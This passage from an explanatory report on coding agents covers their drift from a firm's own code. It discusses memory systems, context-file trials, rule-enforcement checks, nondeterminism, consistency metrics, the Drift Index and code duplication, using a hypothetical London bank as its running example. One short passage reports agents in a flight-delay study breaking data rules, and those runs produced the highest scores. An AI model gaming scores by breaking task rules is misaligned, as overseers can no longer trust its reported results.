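similarity × (passes + 1) ÷ (passes + faults + 2)

Passes and faults are the number of times later code that reused the stored task succeeded or failed. A new entry gets half of its similarity score, and one with eight passes and no faults gets 90%. Repeated faults lower this share, so advice that keeps failing moves down the list.

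The new code then runs against the tests. If it fails, a model judges whether the code misused each function and rewrites the guideline for any function it did misuse. At the bank, if a test failed because an agent had passed thousandths to `adj_amt2`, the model would rewrite the guideline to specify ten-thousandths.

Li and colleagues used the same two libraries, five models and three retrieval methods. Adding MemCoder raised first-attempt success by an average of 18.41 percentage points. The gains varied a lot. GLM-4-Plus's success rate rose from 33.1% to 69.2% on ndonnx with one retrieval method, but by only two points on numba-cuda with another.

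Part of the improvement comes from extra information, since plain retrieval didn't include the results of earlier attempts. But the researchers tested two general-purpose memory systems that had the same feedback, and MemCoder beat the better one by an average of 20 points, so how it organises the notes also seems to matter.

Different models relied on different notes. On numba-cuda, GLM-4-Plus dropped from 71% to 53% without the notes on single functions, but only to 68% without the past tasks. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 46% to 16% without the past tasks, presumably because it had been adapting solutions from similar tasks. A benchmark of 187 tasks on a single library may offer more chances to reuse solutions than ordinary work at a bank.

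Running the memory with GLM-4-Plus cost only about $2.84 extra over both benchmarks. Errors in the notes are a bigger concern than cost. Li and colleagues checked 150 of MemCoder's judgements and guidelines by hand and found about 19% of them wrong.

The memory also depends on tests, and code that shows coding drift often passes them. If an agent builds the bank's payment screen with a public calendar library and every test succeeds, a system like MemCoder would store the whole solution as a success and offer it to the agent that builds the next screen. To prevent this, a firm could limit the memory to code that an engineer has approved.

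### Trials of context files

Context files are much easier to adopt than training or memory, and more than 60,000 public repositories already have one. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of the controlled trials covered here. The trial used 300 tasks from popular Python projects that had no context files and 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written them. Four agents attempted each task without a context file and with a model-generated one. They also attempted the 138 tasks with the developers' own files.

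| File and tasks | Change in success rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written, popular projects | −0.5% | +20% |
| Model-written, lesser-known projects | −2% | +23% |
| Developer-written, lesser-known projects | +2.4% | up to +19% |

None of the three changes in success was statistically significant. The developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038), but the study made four such comparisons. If the files made no difference and the comparisons were independent, there would be about a one-in-seven chance of at least one result that strong. Human-written files could plausibly be better, because a generated file mostly repeats what an agent could read for itself, but the evidence is weak.

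Agents with a context file ran more tests and searched and read more files, which explains the extra cost. Most of the generated files included an overview of the codebase, and so did 8 of the 12 written by developers. The overviews didn't help agents reach the relevant files in fewer steps.

Specific instructions had a much clearer effect. Agents used `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. For tools specific to a project, the figures were 2.5 and under 0.05. Projects that mention a tool also have a use for it, so the difference can't all be attributed to the file. Still, this is the best sign in the study that a line about `next_settlement_day` would work. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out generated files for now and limiting human-written ones to requirements, such as unusual conventions,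 that agents can't find in existing documentation.

Later trials don't settle the question. The null result in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* comes from only 17 tasks in three Python projects. Claude Code passed 53% of its runs without a context file and 56% with one, while Codex passed 59% without and 57% with. With so few tasks, the experiment would have missed even a 30-point improvement almost half the time. The near misses are more informative. Agents failed in those runs because they made mistakes in difficult code, which no fact in a context file would have prevented.

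The context file did change how Claude worked on one project, a compiler. The file included a warning that the full set of tests takes over 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and its working time fell by about a quarter. These results come from five tasks, so they are only suggestive, but they fit an earlier study by Lulla and colleagues, which found that context files reduced running time and output.

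*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) mentions another evaluation in which such files did help agents finish tasks. There is even less evidence for advice on how to write the files. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out that nobody had tested common tips, such as staying under about 300 lines, by changing one feature at a time. According to *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, McMillan has since run 1,650 Claude Code sessions and found that a file's structure had no detectable effect on whether the agent followed it.

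All of these success results come from tests of whether the code works, which can miss a change in code reuse. Lulla and colleagues have registered a plan for a study that may test reuse directly, by examining how the setup of Claude Code and Codex, including context files, affects which libraries the agents add.

### When context misleads

A context file can become outdated when the code changes. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* reports that Codex rewrote existing code to match a context file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's own tests then failed in 17 of those runs. If the bank replaces `next_settlement_day` with a new service and nobody updates the file, an agent could put the old routine back.

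The remedy can be simple. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* describes another experiment in which one added sentence raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. A firm can also set its build to fail when the context file names a component that no longer exists or is deprecated. InfoQ's *Comprehension at AI Speed*, a practitioner's account and not a trial, recommends a "context store", a versioned record of what the designers intended that both people and agents consult. Versioning at least lets engineers see when a rule last changed. Written context is also easier to correct than a fine-tuned model, because engineers can delete individual lines.

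Leaving context out doesn't remove the problem either, because an agent without a context file may copy one of the forty old programs that still call the bank's deprecated `add_working_days`.

Company context also takes up space in the model's context window, though a catalogue needs little. Sixty components at 30 tokens each take 1,800 tokens, under 1% of a 200,000-token window. Full documentation for 20,000 functions, at 100 tokens each, would take two million tokens, ten times that window. Gloaguen and colleagues found that a file's length had no significant effect, though the developer-written files in their study averaged only 641 words.

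Retrieving irrelevant material can make a model much worse at tasks it could otherwise do. Zhang and colleagues tested models on simple Python exercises that needed no special library. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 85% of them on its own, but only 59% when retrieval added numba-cuda documentation. One exercise asked whether the keys of a dictionary were all lower case or all upper case, and another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, tried to send the dictionary to a graphics card. After training on the same library, the Qwen model still solved 84% of the exercises, so training did much less harm to ordinary work. Larger and newer models are probably harder to distract.

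Agents may not open documents that are left out of the prompt, even when they need them. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* found that, without a reminder, agents opened a separate policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. The best arrangement is probably a short catalogue that is always in the prompt, with pointers to longer documents.

A catalogue could also discourage an agent from searching further, as the list of earlier functions seemed to do in RepoReuse. But Gloaguen and colleagues saw agents search more with a context file, possibly because many context files include instructions for tests and other checks, while a list of functions can look complete. The bank could easily test whether it helps to end its list with a sentence explaining that the list covers only payments and that agents should search for anything else.

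### Checks that do not rely on the agent

Agents can ignore anything in a prompt, even a perfect catalogue. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) turns the rules in a context file into programs that check the agent's work. A model first rewrites each rule so that it makes sense on its own, then generates code to enforce it.

One kind of ContextCov check intercepts commands. The context file for Microsoft's code editor VS Code forbids `npm run compile`, so ContextCov blocks that command and returns the rule and the correct procedure. Another kind searches the code's structure for forbidden patterns. A third maps the dependencies between parts of the system, and could catch a bank screen that reads the payments database directly instead of going through the central service. Where a rule needs judgement, a model reviews the change and issues a warning without blocking it.

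On 300 tasks from 12 Python projects, agents complied with 88.3% of the rules under ContextCov, 67.0% when the rules were only in the prompt, and 50.3% when a model was asked to reflect on the changes. All three methods allowed up to five rounds of feedback. ContextCov's checks didn't reduce the agents' ability to solve the tasks.

A firm can enforce its rules on libraries without using a model. The build can list every outside library that a program loads and fail if one isn't on the approved list. The agent then gets an error message, as it would from a compiler, and tries again. At the bank, the message for a calendar library could name `next_settlement_day`, so that the agent learns about the routine when it needs it. The same check applies to human engineers and to every agent, regardless of its model's age or context window size.

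This would deal with most of the public substitutes in DesignVerse's test, and a compiler would catch most of the invented interfaces. Some public code would still get through, because an agent could misuse a library that the bank has approved for another purpose, or copy the library's source code into the repository, where the check would no longer detect it. Engineers need a way to approve exceptions, or the rule will force them to keep using the bank's MD5 password code.

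The rule could make things worse. An agent that can't use the public calendar may write its own, and the build will accept it. Unless a reviewer notices and asks for the bank's routine instead, the bank will have swapped a maintained calendar for one that nobody will update for the next extra bank holiday.

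## Repeatable answers and the ratio of code read to code accepted

Constantin reports that when DesignVerse repeated a task, the unmanaged agents gave the same answer 61% to 69% of the time, and DesignVerse's system did so 97% of the time. Another measure, the Drift Index, compares the amount of code an agent analyses with the amount of its code that engineers accept. Neither number measures coding drift directly, because an agent can repeat a wrong choice every time and can improve its Drift Index by duplicating the firm's code.

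### Why the same task gets different answers

A model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software running it usually picks one at random, favouring the likelier tokens. A setting called temperature controls how strongly. If a token has probability p at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is

p^(1/T) ÷ (the sum of p^(1/T) over all possible tokens)

If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 69% and 31%. At a temperature of zero, the model should always choose the most likely token, but *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) notes that this makes the output predictable only in theory.

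In practice, answers still vary at temperature 0. *WatchPoint* (2026) includes two runs of the same coding model at this setting, under conditions that were identical until a first attempt failed. On the first attempt, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in one run and failed in the other.

Rounding is one reason a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Computers round as they add, so the order of a sum can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and adding 100 to that gives 101. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that servers process several users' requests in one batch, and that the batch size can change the order of the sums. An engineer's result can therefore depend on how busy the service is. Specially written server code can make the outputs identical.

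These differences matter only when the model's choice is fairly open. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that they had a negligible effect on tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1, and a significant effect on those with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. If an agent at the London bank is about equally likely to search for "settlement" or "calendar", rounding can decide which search it runs.

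A different search can then lead to different code. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. Runs of the same task usually diverged within the first 1% of their length. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the agent had to change how Django splits lists into pages. The model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, after which one run continued with "Let me search" and looked inside a single file, while the other wrote "Let me check" and searched a whole directory. The narrow search led to a patch in the wrong place, which broke the program, and the wider search led to a correct fix.

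Unclear requests can also make answers vary between runs. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats them as a source of variation separate from randomness and changes of plan. For example, "Show when the payment will arrive" doesn't specify whether to account for the cut-off time for same-day payments, so two runs could reasonably give different answers.

Benchmark averages hide most of this, because an average can stay steady while individual results change. In *EvoWeb* (2026), three full evaluations of Claude Fable 5 gave overall grades with a standard deviation of only 0.004, compared with gaps of 0.05 or more between tiers of models. DeepSWE-preview, one of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per run, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. Given five attempts at each task, it solved 52.9% at least once but only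 15.5% every time.

### What counts as the same answer

Suppose an agent builds the bank's payment screen ten times. Seven versions call `next_settlement_day` and three use a public calendar. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) defines answer consistency as the share of runs that give the most common answer, which here is 70%. Another reasonable definition is the chance that two runs agree. Ten runs make 45 pairs, of which 21 agree on `next_settlement_day` and 3 agree on the public calendar, so the chance is 24 in 45, or 53%.

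Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, average over pairs when they compare the steps agents take, but use another formula for success and failure:

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of runs that succeed. If only the seven versions with the bank's routine count as successes, p is 0.7 and the score is 16%. The same ten runs score 70%, 53% or 16%, depending on the measure.

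DesignVerse's 61% to 69% therefore means little without a definition of what it measures. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the figure is 65%, the middle of the range. If 65% is the share of runs that give the most common answer, two runs agree only about 55% of the time. If it is the chance that two runs agree, about 77% of runs give the most common answer.

The number of runs also matters. An agent that chose between two answers by coin toss would give its most common answer 69% of the time on average with five runs per task, and 62% with ten. These figures almost exactly match the two ends of DesignVerse's range. Agents A and B were probably not guessing on every task, since an agent that is steady on some tasks and erratic on others can have the same average. But ruling out guessing would require the number of runs and the results for each task. DesignVerse's 97% is high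 by either definition.

Someone also has to decide when two pieces of code count as the same. This is easy on a multiple-choice test, where the answer is one letter. But if two versions of the payment screen call the same date routine and name their variables differently, they would match when compared by the components they use but not by their text.

*Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) shows how much this choice can matter. Four models attempted 50 bug fixes five times each, and Mehta compared the number of steps, the commands and the finished patches.

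| Model | Variation in number of steps | Similarity of commands | Similarity of patches | Runs that fixed the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17.7% | 0.13 | 0.13 | 65% |
| GPT-5 | 30.3% | 0.07 | 0.29 | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.9% | 0.32 | 0.42 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.1% | 0.12 | 0.31 | 18% |

Claude's model had the steadiest number of steps and fixed the most bugs, but its patches were the least alike. A firm choosing an agent by patch similarity would have picked Gemini's, and Mehta attributes part of that similarity to commands the model repeated in loops. For a firm worried about drift, the most useful definition of repeatability would be that runs call the same internal components, even if the rest of the code differs.

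### Repeatable mistakes

An agent that uses the public calendar in all ten versions of the payment screen is perfectly repeatable, even though it never uses the bank's routine. Mehta found many failures of this kind. On 19 of the 50 tasks, GPT-5 submitted a patch in all five runs, but none worked. The failed patches for a task were much more alike than patches for unrelated tasks, which suggests the model misread the bug the same way each time. Asking GPT-5 to explain how it understood the bug before editing raised its success rate only from 44.4% to 46.0%. *SWE-NFI* (2026) similarly attributes some agents' steady scores to consistently limited performance.

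Agreement between runs is still some evidence of a right answer. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, four models answered 200 questions ten times each by searching a set of documents. When a model's runs on a question followed only one or two different sequences of actions, it was right 82% to 87% of the time, compared with 41% to 65% when they followed four or more. Part of the gap arises because easy questions produce both agreement and right answers. Depending on the model, 5.5% to 10% of questions had consistent runs but a wrong majority answer.

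DesignVerse's figures may contain repeated mistakes too. If its 97% is the chance that two runs choose the same component, on the same tasks as the 92% score for using the firm's own components, then only 3% of pairs disagree. Even if each of those pairs has one hit and one miss, the miss comes first in only half of them, or 1.5% of all pairs. The first run misses the right component 8% of the time, so in at least 6.5% of pairs, or about four-fifths of those misses, the second run would miss too.

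Such misses are hard to notice by rerunning the task, but they are easier to fix than intermittent ones. If an agent always overlooks the bank's rounding routine, an engineer can write one instruction and check that the problem has gone. One good result after the change is weak evidence of a fix if the agent used to overlook the routine in only three runs out of ten.

Variation also means that a second attempt may succeed where the first failed. The middle figures for the unmanaged agents are 57% for using internal components and 65% for agreement between two runs, so 35% of pairs disagree. A second attempt could then correct at most 17.5% of tasks, raising the share with the right component to 74.5%. If attempts were independent, at least one of three would find the component in 1 − 0.43³ = 92% of tasks, as often as DesignVerse's system. But independent attempts would agree only about 51%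 of the time, not 65%, so the agents probably miss the same components repeatedly.

The firm would also need a way to identify the good attempt. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, running each of six pairings of agent and model 52 times. Keeping the best of three attempts reliably gave a better program, but only after the researchers had rejected attempts that broke the rules on data. Ten of the 312 runs broke those rules, including the seven with the highest scores. The bank would have to check each attempt's use of approved libraries before comparing how well the screens work.

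Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka also found that identical runs differed from each other more than the six pairings' averages did. When they compared pairings on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. A bank that tries two similar agents on one task, three times each, may well buy the worse one.

### What could have produced the 97%

Company context should make an agent's answers more repeatable. If the prompt already names `next_settlement_day`, the probability that the agent calls it may rise from about 50% to nearly 100%, and random token sampling would then have little effect.

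A lower temperature could also explain some of the difference, since DesignVerse ran its own model and could have chosen a lower setting than Agents A and B used. In one harness tested by Bjarnason and colleagues, lowering DeepSWE-preview's temperature from 1 to 0 moved the typical point where two runs split from the 5th token to the 56th, but cut its success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%. Another model, Devstral-2, did about equally well at both of its settings. A test of company context on a single model would therefore also need to keep the temperature constant.

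### When a firm needs repeatability

Rabanser and colleagues point out that regulators require flight-critical software to be deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same behaviour. This requirement applies to the program on the aircraft. A coding agent can write such a program differently each time, as a human programmer would, and the version engineers accept can still be fully deterministic.

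The rules for the tools that engineers use are more relevant. DO-178C is the main standard for software on aircraft, and DO-330 covers tool qualification, which means showing that a tool is fit for its role. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* recognises both in Europe. According to AFuzion's *DO-330 Introduction*, a tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that the certification standard requires, unless someone verifies its output.

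So an agent can write Ada for a cockpit display without being repeatable, as long as engineers verify the code as thoroughly as they would a colleague's. To replace one of those checks with the agent, the firm would need to qualify it, which would probably be very hard for a tool that changed its verdict on a third of repeated reviews.

Repeatability matters outside certified systems when a firm divides one job into many similar tasks. Suppose the bank asks an agent to add arrival dates to forty screens, one task per screen, and the agent calls `next_settlement_day` 70% of the time. About 28 screens will use the bank's routine and 12 will use something else. If the agent chose the same public calendar library all forty times, the bank would at least have only one library to replace.

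Consistency also matters for audits because, as Rabanser and colleagues note, varying sequences of actions make compliance harder to check. They add that firms may not want consistency in open-ended creative work. For example, if the bank wants five different designs for its payment screen, an agent that returns the same one five times has failed.

### What the Drift Index counts

Tătaru describes the Drift Index, in full the "Engineering AI Drift Index", as the ratio between the code an agent analyses and the generated code that engineers accept into existing systems:

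Drift Index = code tokens analysed ÷ generated code tokens accepted

Across the 15 codebases, agents without company context had a median ratio of code read to code accepted of 10:1. In a separate analysis of one client's legacy system, the ratio reached 150:1. That isn't typical of the benchmark, and the client's tasks may have been quite different from the benchmark's.

"Analysed" could mean several things. In the ten-step example of the Codex loop, the prompt ended at 20,000 tokens, but the model processed 110,000 in total. If all of that text is code and engineers accept 2,000 tokens of new code, the index is 10:1 counting the final prompt and 55:1 counting everything processed. It would also depend on how files that the agent opens twice are counted. Neither count translates directly into money, since servers can reuse earlier computation. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that the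 same job on the same model cost $0.08 through one agent and $1.86 through another, largely for that reason.

A context layer makes the ratio harder to calculate because it can do much of its reading in advance. Suppose software indexes all 12 million tokens of the bank's code, then supplies an agent with 2,000 tokens for a task that ends in 400 accepted tokens. The ratio is 5:1 if only the 2,000 count. If the bank spreads the indexing over 1,000 tasks, each task gains another 12,000 tokens and the ratio becomes 35:1. A comparison between DesignVerse's system and an unmanaged agent would need to use the same counting rule for both.

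"Accepted" is also ambiguous, since an engineer may accept 400 tokens and rewrite half of them the next morning. If the engineer rejects the whole change, the denominator is zero and the task has no ratio. Adding up the tokens across a whole codebase avoids the zeros, but a few large tasks can then dominate the result.

Even with fixed rules, the amount of reading varies between runs. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) repeated tasks ten times on cleaner and messier versions of the same code. Token use varied widely between identical runs, and the number of files read varied more. With the cleaner code, agents used fewer input tokens on 16 of the 27 tasks but opened more files on 17. Counting files instead of tokens could therefore change which codebase looks better. Random variation could easily explain a small difference in the index on a few tasks, but it is unlikely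 to explain a fifteenfold difference across many.

### Testing the index on the bank's code

The index has a more basic problem, which better counting wouldn't solve. Assuming that a low ratio is supposed to be good, it ranks these invented cases in nearly the wrong order:

| What the agent does | Code tokens analysed | New tokens accepted | Drift Index | Drift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the units in a call to `adj_amt2` | 4,500 | 30 | 150:1 | No |
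| Finds and calls `next_settlement_day` | 4,000 | 40 | 100:1 | No |
| Reads `next_settlement_day`, then rewrites it | 4,000 | 400 | 10:1 | Yes |
| Writes its own calendar after opening one file | 400 | 800 | 0.5:1 | Yes |
| Deletes two unused date routines | 6,000 | 0 | Undefined | No |

The correct 30-token fix has the same ratio of code read to code accepted as DesignVerse's most troubled client. Calling the existing routine looks ten times worse than rewriting it, because reuse makes the new code shorter. The agent with the best score read almost no code and added another holiday calendar for the bank to maintain.

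Engineers might notice the duplicates and reject them, which would raise the index, as DesignVerse presumably intends. But a working calendar that passes its tests is easy to accept without noticing that it's a duplicate. In RepoReuse, the agent that opened about twice as many files also reused more of the original library, so extra reading can help prevent drift.

The index does reflect two real costs, reading and rejected work, and a little algebra separates them:

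Drift Index = (code tokens analysed ÷ code tokens generated) ÷ acceptance rate

The acceptance rate is the share of generated code tokens that engineers accept. Faros, a software vendor, analysed data from 22,000 developers and reported in its *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) that 60% of AI-generated code reaches codebases. At that rate, an index of 10:1 means an agent analyses six tokens for each one it generates.

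An index of 150:1 could arise in two ways. The agent may analyse 90 tokens for each one it generates, with engineers accepting 60% of the result, or it may analyse only six, with engineers accepting 4%. A better search tool might help in the first case. In the second, engineers reject nearly everything the agent writes, and the firm should probably stop using it for that kind of work until it knows why.

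A firm could use the index to track one agent on similar tasks, with the same counting rules each month. A rise would be a reason to check whether the agent is reading more code or having more of its own code rejected. Using the index as a target would be risky, because an agent can lower it by reading less and writing longer code.

The index can indicate drift only when read alongside the reuse rate, which would separate a call to `next_settlement_day` from a rewritten copy. It also has to be read alongside the acceptance rate and the size and type of the tasks, because a month of small corrections will look worse than a month of new screens. Engineers would have to inspect a sample of the accepted code to find public substitutes and home-made copies, because the index counts both as successful work.

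## How missed reuse builds up in a codebase

Once engineers accept a home-made copy, it becomes part of the firm's code, and later agents treat it as such. One copy rarely matters much, but when there are several, somebody has to find and change each one whenever the underlying rule changes.

### One tax rule in three places

Suppose the London bank rents out safe-deposit boxes for £250 a year plus VAT. Its approved routine, `vat_on_fee`, calculates the VAT at 20%, and the payments system uses it to charge the customer. One agent misses the routine and writes its own version for the booking screen. Another does the same for the annual invoice. All three versions give £50, and every test passes.

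If the government raises VAT to 22%, an engineer will change `vat_on_fee` and the bank will collect £305, but the booking screen and the invoice will still show £300. The engineer also has to find and change two extra copies of the calculation, which don't mention `vat_on_fee`. If a search finds each extra copy 80% of the time, it will find both 64% of the time. With ten extra copies, it would find them all 11% of the time.

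The copies also diverge. When customers complain about the invoice, another engineer corrects the rate there and adds an exception for people who paid before the change. The other two versions lack the exception. Anyone who later tries to merge the three has to find out which one follows the law, and can't tell from the code alone.

*Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues, 2026) includes a real pair of this kind from doccano, a tool for labelling text. Two functions in separate files delete the items a user has selected, one for labels and the other for comments. Only one checks that the items belong to the user. The difference may be deliberate, or somebody may have forgotten the check. The pair comes from a 2021 snapshot, before ChatGPT, so such duplicates can arise without coding agents.

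In RepoReuse, agents seemed to pick up some of their calls from earlier code, so later agents can also imitate a copy. This habit helps when the earlier code is right. Suppose forty of the bank's screens call `vat_on_fee` and agents build 360 more. An agent writes its own version one time in seven, roughly the rate at which RepoReuse's agents added duplicates. If all the other agents call the original, about 51 of the 400 screens end up with duplicate code. If each of them instead imitates a randomly chosen existing screen, about 112 do.

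### Agents that extend their own programs

In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when agents repeatedly extend their own code. The benchmark has 36 problems, each divided into three to eight stages called checkpoints, with 196 checkpoints in total. The agent writes the first version in an empty folder. At each later checkpoint, it receives a new specification and its existing files, but not the earlier conversation. The specification describes only the program's external behavior, and the agent never sees the tests.

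In one problem, the agent must build a tool that searches code. The first version handles only Python, the second adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that writes Python-specific logic throughout the first version will have to rewrite much of it twice.

Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of decline. The first, structural erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complex. It uses cyclomatic complexity, or CC, which counts the independent paths through a function, so each added `if` normally raises it by one:

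mass of a function = CC × √(lines of code in the function)

erosion = mass of all functions with CC above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

Suppose a program has three small functions, each with a CC of 4 and 16 lines, and one large function with a CC of 12 and 64 lines. Each small function has a mass of 4 × 4 = 16, and the large one has a mass of 12 × 8 = 96. Erosion is 96 ÷ 144, or 67%. It rises if the agent adds the next feature as more branches in the large function, and falls if the agent writes another small function instead.

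The second measure is

verbosity = lines that are wasteful or duplicated ÷ all lines

A line is wasteful if it matches one of 137 patterns, such as writing code to find a minimum instead of calling Python's `min()`. It is duplicated if it repeats the structure of code elsewhere in the program. A line that meets both criteria counts only once.

None of the 15 models finished a single problem. GPT 5.5 did best, passing all current and earlier tests at 14.8% of checkpoints. Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions per program rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded the main function of a command-line program from 38 lines to 240, repeating the same pair of branches for each of seven options instead of writing a shared helper.

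Wasteful patterns accounted for most of the verbosity. On Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard, duplicated lines make up about 5% to 15% of the code, and wasteful patterns 23% to 38%. But verbosity grew during a run almost entirely because of duplication, which rose by 96% while the density of wasteful patterns barely changed. So the agents repeated more and more of their own code, as they did in RepoReuse.

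Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python repositories, using up to 30 commits (saved changes) from each one's history:

| | Agents | Repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

Only 18 of the 473 repositories were more verbose than the average agent program. Size doesn't explain the gap, since erosion was about the same in all the repositories, from small hobby projects to frameworks with two million lines. The verbosity comparison is less fair, because the researchers drew the wasteful patterns partly from habits they had observed in agents. The patterns may miss human habits that waste just as many lines.

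The rates per step are even harder to compare, because an agent's step is a whole new feature while a repository's is the gap between two randomly chosen commits, which might be a day or a year apart. The claim that agents decline five to seven times faster therefore deserves much less weight than the difference in levels.

SlopCodeBench also doesn't show that messy code caused later failures. Agents passed the core tests at 64.6% of checkpoints at the start and 35.5% at the end, but later checkpoints may simply be harder. A researcher could test this by giving some agents a clean version of the program halfway through and comparing their later results with those of agents that continue with their own code.

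### Prompts against slop

The main results come from a prompt that only asked agents to solve the problem and keep track of the outside libraries they used. Orlanski and colleagues tried two others on three OpenAI models. One listed bad habits to avoid, and the other asked for a written plan before any code. The list had the larger effect on quality:

| Model | Erosion, basic prompt | Erosion, with list | Checkpoints solved, basic prompt | Checkpoints solved, with list |
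|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 10.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 14.8% | 9.2% |

With the list, the code was cleaner from the first checkpoint, but except with GPT 5.4, it kept getting worse at about the same rate. The two prompts raised the cost of a checkpoint by an average of 12%. GPT 5.5 solved 11 fewer of the 196 checkpoints with the list, which may be a real trade-off or partly luck.

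An instruction in the bank's context file not to duplicate code would probably have a similar effect. It should improve each new piece of code, but it doesn't show agents that `vat_on_fee` exists or fix the copies already there.

Newer models may do better, but the results are mixed. Among OpenAI's models, erosion fell from 0.73 with GPT 5.2 Codex to 0.49 with GPT 5.5, while among Anthropic's it rose over a similar period, from 0.70 with Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 with Opus 4.7. Both companies have since released stronger models, so these trends may not hold in late 2026. The American government funded the research through DARPA and the National Science Foundation. Snorkel AI also funded it, and the company sells data and evaluations to AI developers, so it gains from demand for harder tests.

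### Figures from companies that measure code

Agents in SlopCodeBench start with nothing and work without reviewers. For real codebases, the most dramatic numbers come from GitClear, which sells software for measuring developers' work, and its partner GitKraken. They analysed 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) gives the results and definitions:

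| Measure | Change | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication | +81% | Runs of five or more repeated lines |
| Moved code | −70% | Commits that rework existing code |
| Legacy refactoring | −74% | Changes to code that nobody had touched for a year |
| Functional connectivity | −35% | Calls to other functions in new commits |
| Error masking | +47% | Code that hides unexpected errors |

The second figure measures moved code, which GitClear treats as a sign of reuse because programmers often move code when they turn it into a shared function. LeadDev reports it as a 70% fall in reuse, but it doesn't measure how often new code calls old code. Functional connectivity comes closer to measuring this, and it fell half as much.

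When an engineer moves the bank's `vat_on_fee` routine into a shared library, the count of moved code goes up once. It doesn't go up again when forty more screens call the routine, though those calls are the reuse a firm wants.

These trends don't show that AI caused the changes, and arithmetic suggests it can't be the whole explanation. AI assisted with a quarter of the commits. If every commit counts equally and the AI-assisted ones contained no moved code, the total would fall by only 25%. For the total to fall by 70%, the other commits would have to contain 60% less moved code than before. People working without AI may have changed their habits too, or GitClear may fail to detect a lot of AI use. AI-assisted commits may also be much larger than the rest, and so account for more of the total. To produce the whole 81% rise in duplication, the AI-assisted commits would need about 4.2 times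 the old rate, which is possible but a lot.

The size of the change also depends on how copying is defined. GitClear's *Canonical List of Data-Backed AI Developer Productivity and Code Quality Research* includes an older series in which copied code rose from 8% of changes in 2021 to 18% in 2025, while moved code fell from 25% to under 10%. LeadDev reported an eightfold increase in duplicated blocks during 2024. The share of moved code can also fall when programmers move as much code as before. If they move 25 of the 100 lines they change, and AI raises the total to 250 while the number moved stays at 25, the share falls to 10%.

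GitClear has an obvious interest here, because its *Developer Cohort Analysis AI Coding Output* offers to produce the same measurements for readers' own teams. But Bill Harding, its chief executive, told LeadDev that duplication had not increased as much in the latest data, and GitClear acknowledges that heavy AI users differ from other programmers in ways that affect its results. Harding described the long-term problem as having "five different implementations of the same thing that are similar yet different".

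Software Improvement Group's *State of Software 2026* (2026) found that AI had written 1.9% of enterprise code in production, and that AI-written Java was less maintainable than human-written Java, especially in large systems. The Dutch company sells Sigrid, the platform that produced the numbers.

SIG identifies AI-written code by its style, using more than 90 features such as line length and blank lines, and claims over 95% accuracy. But AI-written code is rare, so if the detector wrongly flags even 1% of human code, about half of the 1.9% is human work, unless SIG corrects for this. The detector covers only Java, C# and Python, so it would find no AI-written COBOL or Ada in the systems DesignVerse tested.

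If the 1.9% is even roughly right, most problems in enterprise code have little to do with AI. SIG rates 86% of code below its recommended level of maintainability, and most of that code is older than coding agents. But the 1.9% will grow. SIG cites a survey by DX, another company that sells measurements of developers' work, in which developers estimated that AI wrote about 30% of the code they merged.

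DX's own data are more mixed. *The State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026) found that DX's measure of how easily developers understand their code rose 3.8% in one quarter, while their confidence that a change won't break anything fell 6.1%. Understanding may have improved because agents can explain unfamiliar functions very well. Confidence would be expected to fall if a change to `vat_on_fee` might leave two other versions of the function unchanged.

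### Projects before and after they adopted agents

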